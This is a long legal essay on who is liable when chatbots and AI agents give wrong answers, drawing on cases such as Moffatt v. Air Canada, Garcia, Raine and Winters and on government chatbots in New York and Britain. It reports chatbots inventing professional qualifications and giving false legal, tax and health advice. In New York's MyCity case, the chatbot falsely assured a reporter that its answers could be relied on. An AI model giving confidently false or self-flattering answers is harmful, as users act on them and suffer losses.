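The CMA and three other British regulators, working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), have acted quickly. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published in October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch these agents. One of the four, the Financial Conduct Authority, has since said that agents need clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

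When Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must tell users about an agent's risks at sign-up and during use, and must make the agent easy to control. It also said that the terms should contain no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Meta changed its terms to make them fairer after talks with the CMA, which gave no details of the changes.

The CMA also advises people to start with an agent's most limited mode and to check its permissions regularly. This is sensible, since only the user knows how much risk they are willing to take. But users can't know how often the agent picks an unsuitable product, so the CMA is right to leave it to suppliers to understand and act on such risks.

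A good record would help with many of these disputes. If the parent says they asked for a 15 kg seat and the provider says the request was for 13 kg, the chat log will settle it, but the provider controls the log. So providers should send the user a copy with every purchase, including the original request and the approval screen exactly as the user saw it.

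## Is an organisation bound by what its chatbot tells customers or citizens?

A customer who keeps a copy of the chat can sometimes make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt did so at the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company chatbot.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounted tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount and tried for months to get it without success, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used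 "misleading words".

### What the tribunal decided

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means a careless false statement that causes someone a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading. Air Canada's own webpage contradicted it.
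3. Air Canada was careless. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not explain what reasonable care would have involved.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the reply. Air Canada objected that the right information was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.
5. Relying on the reply caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

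Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. This was compensation for a false statement, and the tribunal did not hold Air Canada to a promise. But it measured the loss by the discounted fare, so Moffatt ended up paying roughly the price the chatbot had offered.

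This was a small claim that one tribunal member decided on paper, and it does not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms without filing a copy of them, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. In an email to fellow private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. A company that filed its terms and had a prominent warning might do better, though it would still have to explain why customers should distrust its chatbot.

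### Later cases about companies

A German court has since examined the same defence much more thoroughly. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a case that a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had brought against Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company. Two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" run it. When someone asked the website's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment, although neither had completed any specialist training. In answer to two more questions, it gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist, and offered an appointment each time.

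Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the material behind it contained no false statements about the doctors. It also said that people know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The court rejected these arguments. Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could control what it said. It showed this after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges added that the question put to the chatbot was an obvious one, so the company should have prevented the false answer before launch. They left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a mistake with a leading question.

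The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach. Patients received no money, but the order did not depend on any of them proving a loss, which is useful in a field where patients may never find out that their doctor lacked a qualification. The ruling is not yet final. The company can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS.

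DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. That is a plausible reading, since the Canadian tribunal inferred carelessness from little more than the wrong answer. But two rulings, one from a small claims tribunal and the other open to appeal, are not much to build on. Another German court ruled in June that Google is responsible for its AI search summaries, and it too rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

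DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026. California has removed one defence in advance. Under a 2025 law known as AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that the customer was partly at fault. (What a harmed user can claim from the developer of the model is a separate question.)

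Some companies honour a chatbot's offer without a ruling. In June 2026 a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a customer's car for about $27,000, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealer. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports that the dealer said the chatbot had confused what the customer owed with what the dealer was willing to pay. Publicity, rather than a court, forced the dealer to pay, and most customers can't count on publicity.

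### When the wrong advice comes from the government

At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to a recording quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). He meant that a city could not risk losing people's trust. But an American who follows wrong official advice may have less legal protection than Air Canada's passenger did.

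Two Supreme Court cases show why. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), farmers told the government's local agents that they were replanting most of their wheat, and the agents said the whole crop was insurable. A federal regulation excluded replanted wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the Court held that the government did not have to pay, even though the farmers did not know about the regulation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder with a disability pension asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. Staff described a rule that Congress had since changed. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months' pension, nearly $4,000. The Court held that wrong advice from officials cannot commit the Treasury to payments that Congress has not authorised.

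Without this rule, a careless clerk could in effect rewrite a statute, and a chatbot could do so thousands of times a day. The Court also feared that agencies would give the public less information if every mistake could cost them money. But the rule leaves the whole loss with the person who asked. An airline passenger can choose another airline next time, while a taxpayer or pension claimant has no other agency to turn to.

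In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) describe their research from 2019 to 2023 on the automated tools US federal agencies use to explain the law. They use "simplexity" for official explanations that make complicated law sound simple without telling the reader what they leave out. A taxpayer who relies on such an explanation may miss an exception that would save her money, or fail to notice a condition she doesn't meet.

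For the part of this research done for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends better procedures, they interviewed technology experts and lawyers at agencies. Osofsky explains in The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* that officials often played down the risks, partly because they thought the tools provided "information" rather than law. That distinction is correct, but it is little use to someone who asked what the law required. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* points out that the people most likely to use these systems cannot afford a lawyer or tax preparer and are also the least able to recognise a mistake.

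The chatbots Osofsky studied in 2022 did not use generative AI, according to Gizmodo. Chatbots of that kind typically choose from answers that staff wrote in advance, which an agency can review before anyone sees them. A generative chatbot may word each reply differently, so an agency cannot review its replies in the same way.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. Officials promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city webpages. The following March, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this was wrong, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases.

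The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its disclaimer, which now told people not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Its answers to the same question also varied. A tenants' lawyer who asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs got an unqualified no, while reporters who typed the same question twice got two very different replies.

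Even a generous rule about relying on official advice would solve only part of this problem. Air Canada could pay for its chatbot's mistake with its own money, but the tips belong to the workers, so a restaurant owner who took a share on the city chatbot's advice would still owe them that money. The city could reasonably do no more than waive its own fine and perhaps compensate the owner for the cost of correcting the mistake.

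The chatbot stayed up for almost two years after the first report. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could help close a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city does not appear to have contacted the business owners who had received wrong answers, and it may not have known who they were.

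A 2025 city law requires the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess such tools and set up a process for public complaints and corrections. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign of it in July, although the city's budget had money for six staff.

### GOV.UK Chat and its published tests

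The British government tested its own chatbot much more carefully. GOV.UK Chat answers questions in the government's app and draws only on guidance on the GOV.UK website. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), written by the team that built the chatbot, reports on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude.

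The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of the published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers answered part of the question correctly. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because the team had designed it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

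Government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. If people instead asked GOV.UK Chat 100,000 questions of the right kind, about 12,000 would get no answer, 79,200 would get an accurate answer, and 8,800 would get a wrong or incomplete one. Without the same figures for helpline staff, it is impossible to say whether that would be an improvement.

The user ratings are weaker evidence. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but these figures seem to come from a survey with 45 responses.

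The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a charity initiative on tax, tested the GOV.UK chatbot with common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a full and correct answer about bank interest, but describes two worse ones. In one, the testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. Repayment depends on total income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with that pension and more than £2,000 from other sources might have to repay. Later in its reply, the chatbot did suggest checking this. It could have asked about other income first, but the question probably didn't look ambiguous.

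The other answer was simply misleading. The testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said no. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Suppose a woman bought a second home for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000. After a £3,000 allowance, her taxable gain is £97,000, and at a rate of 24% she owes £23,280. She has given the house away, so she has no sale money to pay it with. (If the house had always been her only home, there would normally be no tax, so the chatbot needed to ask whether she had lived there.)

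LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. It published no score, so its examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Other outsiders could now run larger tests, because the Open Data Institute (ODI) has released test questions and code for checking how well language models answer British citizens' questions.

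### Could she hold the government to its answer?

English law gives the woman a better argument than she would have in the United States. If a public body clearly promises or states how it will treat someone, that person may have a legitimate expectation, which a court can protect when it would be unfair for the body to go back on its word. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients a home for life, and the Court of Appeal stopped it from closing the home.

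Taxpayers can also rely on this principle, because the tax authority has some discretion in collecting tax. But the authority's statement must be clear and free of relevant qualifications, and a taxpayer who asked for a ruling must have disclosed all the important facts. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), a businessman relied on an official booklet about when people who move abroad stop being resident for tax. The Supreme Court accepted that a clear statement in such a booklet could bind the tax authority, but found that this one did not say what he claimed.

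The woman with the second home would probably lose as well. The app's answer, "No tax is due", is clear enough, but the app tells new users to double-check its answers, and a court could easily treat that as a qualification. Her one-line question also left out when she had bought the house and whether she had lived in it. The rule protects only people who disclosed everything, so it will seldom protect lay users. She would also have to bring a special kind of court case, normally within three months, and it could cost more than the tax.

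| Who followed the wrong answer | What the law asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An airline customer in British Columbia | Was the statement careless, and was it reasonable to rely on it? | Compensation |
| A federal pensioner in the United States | Does a statute authorise the payment? | No payment, however clear the advice was |
| An English taxpayer | Was the statement clear and unqualified, and did she disclose all the facts? | Possible protection, but probably not for a short chat |

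Penalties are more promising to reform than the tax itself. American law already requires the tax service to cancel a penalty caused by its wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate facts. It is doubtful whether a chatbot's reply would count. A legislature could say that it does, and this would cost the Treasury very little, because the person would still owe the tax.

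### Does an official name make people check less?

A government logo might well make people less likely to check a chatbot's answer. The court in Hamm assumed something similar about company chatbots. It said, without citing a study, that many consumers trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on what they call organisation-backed advisers, such as a bank's or a clinic's chatbot, and concluded that the evidence needed to settle this does not yet exist.

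One review distinguishes between whether people suspect an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. All 18 studies in the review's main table looked at whether people acted on answers, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. Most of the studies also used an assistant with no organisation behind it. An agency could fill this gap quite easily by showing volunteers the same wrong answer with and without its logo, and recording how many opened the official page.

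User satisfaction cannot replace that measurement. In one experiment in the review, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. British officials found that users liked having links to check answers at source, but did not report how many people followed them.

Blanchard and colleagues also note that an organisation's marketing can undo its own warnings. New York promised "trusted information" and then told people not to rely on it. In Britain, GOV.UK Chat is advertised as giving "instant, clear and reliable answers" (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), while its opening screens encourage people to double-check. Organisations that want people to check a chatbot's answers should not advertise it as saving them that step.

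### Making official answers safer to rely on

In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service's first test of an answer is "groundedness", which means that the answer strictly follows the official text the system has found. Every public chatbot should meet this standard, but it is not enough. Aesthetify said that its chatbot drew only on accurate text from the company, yet the chatbot still invented qualifications. GOV.UK Chat got the tax on the house wrong although it had access to the guidance. A chatbot should therefore also show the passage it relied on and the date from which the rule applies. The pharmacy chain's app, for example, could show the relevant passage of the leaflet. Blank and Osofsky recommend showing such dates and telling people when the law is unsettled or has recently changed.

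People also need a copy of the conversation. Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot, and LITRG advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers. This only helps people who think to do it, so the service could send each user a dated copy, as an agent's provider should after a purchase, and include the official text behind the answer. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to keep such records themselves. If a legislature then protected people from penalties when they had followed a saved answer, some might ask leading questions until they got the reply they wanted, but the copy would show those questions.

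A record also makes corrections possible. When an agency finds that its chatbot has been giving a wrong answer, it should look for other people who received it and tell them, much as a manufacturer recalls a faulty product. The government could do this for GOV.UK Chat, whose users sign in with an email address. The drawback is that the government would keep a record of what people asked about their debts or benefits. Deleting the records by a fixed date and letting people opt out of having their questions stored would reduce the privacy risk.

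From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the business can instead schedule the conversation within one business day. Public bodies should offer at least as much, since their users cannot get the service elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet pass people to an adviser, though its team is working on this.

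But Moffatt did speak to a person, an Air Canada representative who quoted the approximate bereavement fare by phone on the day of the chat. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule against applying later. Moffatt had no reason to ask about it, because the chatbot had apparently already answered that question. An adviser who takes over from a chatbot should therefore also check what it has told the customer.

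Finally, people who do not use the chatbot need an equally good route to advice. GOV.UK Chat was available only in an app when LITRG tested it, so people without a smartphone could not use it. One of its aims is to reduce demand on helplines. In the United States, Blank and Osofsky's *Automating Federal Agencies* notes, the Trump administration has proposed replacing many federal workers with automated systems. People who phone will benefit if a chatbot shortens the queue, but they will lose their only source of advice if the government uses it as a reason to close the phone line. Any protection for people who rely on a saved answer should therefore also cover advice by phone or letter, with a written copy for the caller.

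## What can a harmed user claim, and from whom?

Moffatt wanted the price difference on two airline tickets, and a screenshot of the chatbot's reply supplied most of the proof. A parent whose child fell ill after being given six doses a day instead of four would have a harder case, because the illness has more than one possible cause and the parent accepted the app's terms before asking anything.

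### What the user agreed to

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for American users offered ChatGPT "as is", meaning without any promise about its quality. Users were not to treat its answers as a "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. The terms limited OpenAI's total liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could therefore recover at most $240. Most disputes had to go to private arbitration instead of court, unless the user opted out within 30 days.

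A company cannot always enforce terms like these. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Other terms don't bind a consumer if they are unfair, but a court has to decide case by case whether they are. Someone who lost money on a bad tax answer therefore has less certain protection than someone who was physically hurt.

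American law varies by state. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was hurt when a new car's steering failed. The maker's printed warranty promised only to replace defective parts, and New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the company rely on that limit. American courts now generally don't let a manufacturer use small print to escape strict liability when its product physically injures a consumer. They are more willing to uphold a waiver in a contract for a service, such as a gym membership. So it matters to the parent whether an assistant is a product or a service.

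The injured person may also never have accepted the terms. The child in the dosing example didn't, and a minor who did accept them can usually cancel the contract. Companies may still use the terms to argue that the user was at fault. In the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the family's lawyer said OpenAI had argued that Adam broke its terms, according to a Bloomberg report by Metz.

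### Four ways to sue

The table uses the version of the dosing example in which the parent asked a pharmacy chain's app. The details vary by state and country.

| Claim | What the user has to prove | Where the parent would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Only the companies know how they tested the app |
| Defective design | The app is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design caused the injury | Showing that a safer design would have asked about the cold syrup or checked the leaflet |
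| Failure to warn | The company should have warned of a danger, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Showing that they would have read the warning and acted on it |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled people, and the user suffered a loss as a result | Showing that a particular claim, such as "reliable", misled them |

The parent could sue the chain, the model's developer, or both. The chain chose to offer dosing advice under its own name, while the developer may have known that the model often got the interval between doses wrong. Each is likely to blame the other, and a court can divide the damages between them. The learned intermediary rule would not help either company, because no professional stood between the app and the parent.

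*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) explains that people in Florida cannot base a claim on the failings of a product's warning label if they did not read it or already knew the risk. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may therefore protect a company in court even if it does little for users.

Design claims can be easier in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there must still prove that a product's design caused her injury, but she can then require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps users who cannot examine how the product works.

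### Proving a cause from outside

The companies hold the system prompt, the model's version number, the test results and the record of how many other parents got the same interval. American plaintiffs can demand such material in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. That takes a lawyer and often years of work. If the child was drowsy for a night and then recovered, the damages would be far less than the cost of that work.

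Even full access might not prove the cause. Recall the invented figures in which 95 children in 100 recover without trouble on the right interval and 94 in 100 on the wrong one. Suppose 10,000 children get the medicine every four hours:

1. About 600 of them have some trouble.
2. On the right interval, about 500 would have had trouble anyway.
3. The app therefore harmed about 100, but nobody can tell which 100.
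4. For any one of the 600, the chance that the wrong interval was to blame is 100 in 600, or about 17%.

A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. From statistics alone, that probability exceeds 50% only if the wrong answer more than doubled the risk. On these numbers, all 600 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for 100 injured children. Evidence about one child, such as a blood test that shows far too much of the medicine, can change the result, but many users will have no such evidence.

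### *Garcia*: claims allowed, then a settlement

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he had become dependent on conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones* that behaved as though they were real people. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge treats the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

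In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated Character.AI as a product, rather than a service as the company had argued, for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms. This did not extend to claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also found enough in the complaint to support a duty of care, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk it could control. Garcia lost one claim, for intentionally inflicted distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at her.

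The judge accepted that the company could make a free speech argument on behalf of users who wanted to receive the chatbot's words. But the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and the judge was "not prepared to hold" that they are "at this stage". The judge left that question open and did not rule on section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* therefore overstates the ruling by describing it as a rejection of the company's free speech defence and of section 230.

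It is unclear how far *Garcia* helps our parent, because courts have long refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who relied on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The app's answer, "150 mg every four hours", looks much like a wrong entry in that book. The parent would do better to complain about the app's design, which let it answer without asking about other medicines or comparing the interval with the official leaflet. A company might reply that this is still a complaint about content, and no appeals court seems to have settled the point for chatbots.

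The ruling also affects whom a harmed user can sue. Garcia's complaint said that Google had supplied technology and computing power that the app could not have existed without. The judge held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. A second defendant that can pay is valuable to a claimant if the first runs out of money.

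In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement "in principle" covered several families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits*, 2026). So no court has found that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The law professor Eric Goldman, who criticised the ruling, suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

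### *Raine*: a dispute about cause

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT made their son dependent on it and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide.

OpenAI answered that November, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

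Both points are relevant, but neither settles the case. An earlier illness doesn't excuse a company that made things worse, since in California a defendant's conduct only has to be a substantial factor in the harm. The 100 referrals could support either side, since they suggest both that ChatGPT kept pointing Adam towards help and that it repeatedly detected the danger. His parents can ask why it carried on with the conversation. What ChatGPT wrote between the referrals matters at least as much as their number.

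*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 12 cases against OpenAI be coordinated and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Lanier Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs, later put the number at 19 (*Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). Coordination lets families share the cost of obtaining documents and expert evidence, but each family must still prove what caused its own loss. As of early December, there appears to be no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable to the Raines, and no trial date.

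A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April a judge refused to pause or dismiss it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge ruled on the case's overlap with the state cases, not on who was to blame.

### *Winters*: the disclaimers that faded

*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed on 21 July 2026, is closer to the dosing example because it concerns ordinary health advice to an adult. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of the complaint, Winters, a pastor, began asking ChatGPT about chronic health problems in June 2024. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, gave him a personalised recovery plan, and reassured him that his dizziness and a tender groin were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism,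 a blood clot in the lungs. The complaint alleges that his doctors blamed long immobility, and that he was immobile because he followed ChatGPT's advice.

Winters also alleges that the safety disclaimers diminished the longer he used ChatGPT. It should be possible to check this in his chat log. Sharma and colleagues found a different kind of decline, in which disclaimers became rarer from one generation of models to the next. If Winters's disclaimers did diminish, he still has to show that keeping them would have made a difference, and OpenAI could point to the experiments in which general warnings barely changed what people did. He would have a better argument about a specific warning, because a tender groin can be a sign of a clot in the leg, and "this could be a blood clot, get it checked today" is much harder to ignore than a line about AI making mistakes.

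His complaint also alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. If a company breaks a law meant to protect people, a court may treat that as carelessness in itself, so Winters could have less to prove. But the court would first have to decide that software can practise medicine. A suit filed in October makes the same allegation about a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

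OpenAI does not seem to have answered Winters publicly. ArentFox Schiff's paragraph headed "OpenAI's Response" describes a product announcement from 5 May, more than two months before he sued. OpenAI said then that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%. Even if that figure is right, it is not evidence about what GPT-4o told Winters a year earlier.

Besides money, Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all diagnosis and treatment questions, and to order GPT-4o destroyed or ban offering it. Blanket refusal would take help away from people who have no doctor. Destroying GPT-4o could hurt other claimants, who may need to test it to prove their cases.

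### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, and as "trustworthy and reliable", when it was not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, failure to discourage suicide and poor tax advice. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

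Florida sued OpenAI in June and also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable (WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). When a wider group of attorneys general opened an investigation that month, OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). The company says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states' claims remain allegations.

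These suits avoid much of the problem of proof, because an attorney general can generally seek penalties or a court order to stop by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. The 100 children in the invented example would matter to the case even though nobody could identify them. OpenAI might reply that "reliable" is ordinary sales talk, too vague to be false, and that it warns people in its terms not to rely on the answers. The second argument could backfire, because advertising a product as reliable while advising against relying on it in the small print is close to what the states are complaining about.

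If a state wins, the people who were hurt would not necessarily be paid. Penalties usually go to the state, although a court can sometimes order refunds or compensation. Users would gain more from OpenAI's internal test results, if the states obtain them and they become public.

### New Jersey's bill

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would settle by statute whether chatbots are products or services. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that it would classify them as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user". A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers both developers and businesses that offer someone else's chatbot, and it applies to general-purpose and customer service chatbots, which many companion-chatbot laws leave out. It also has rules on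 privacy and on passing off a chatbot's output as professional advice, with penalties of $5,000 per violation.

The bill is based on the People-First model bill, which EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. An Assembly committee approved it 5–1 on 19 October, with one abstention, and it went next to the Appropriations Committee. It still has to pass both chambers and reach the governor. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 per violation for certain harms but would excuse those that had made reasonable efforts to prevent them.

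Ordinary strict liability still requires a defect. The duty in A5607, as Giella quotes it, is about injury, so a user might not have to identify what was wrong with the chatbot, which would be a large change. But the duty may not cover the child who took the medicine in the dosing example, because the parent was the user. A court might well read the duty to include the child, but it would be safer for legislators to say so explicitly.

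### Europe and Britain

The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an assistant already on sale by then probably stays under the old rules until its developer changes it substantially.

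The new rules would help our parent in several ways:

- The claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not carelessness.
- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it. The company can try to prove otherwise.
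- A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, which could include the pharmacy chain.
- The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

The presumptions would not be enough for the 600 families if each could show only a 17% chance of a link, because each still has to show that a link is likely. They would help more in proving the defect, which the parents cannot see.

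The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost money because of a wrong answer about tax could not claim under it. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A wrong dosing interval is a very similar mistake. The parent can argue that software produced it and that software is now a product, but courts have yet to decide how to distinguish information from software.

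Each EU country has to pass its own law by 9 December. A directive binds governments and does not by itself let one private party sue another, so a parent in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the old national law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

Britain has not followed. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which deals with safety regulation, defines a product as a "tangible item", which fits a thermometer containing software better than a chatbot. Compensation comes under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies to goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether an app on its own counts as goods. The Law Commission began reviewing the 1987 act in 2025. For now, a British parent would have to prove negligence, or rely on a contract if they had paid for the app.

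| | Covers a stand-alone chatbot? | Must the user prove carelessness? | Special help with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| American case law | Unsettled | Not for a defective product | Discovery |
| New Jersey A5607 (a bill) | Yes | No | Possibly no need to prove a defect |
| New EU directive | Yes | No | Disclosure and presumptions |
| UK 1987 act | Doubtful | Not if the act applies | None |

### Should providers pay even when they were careful?

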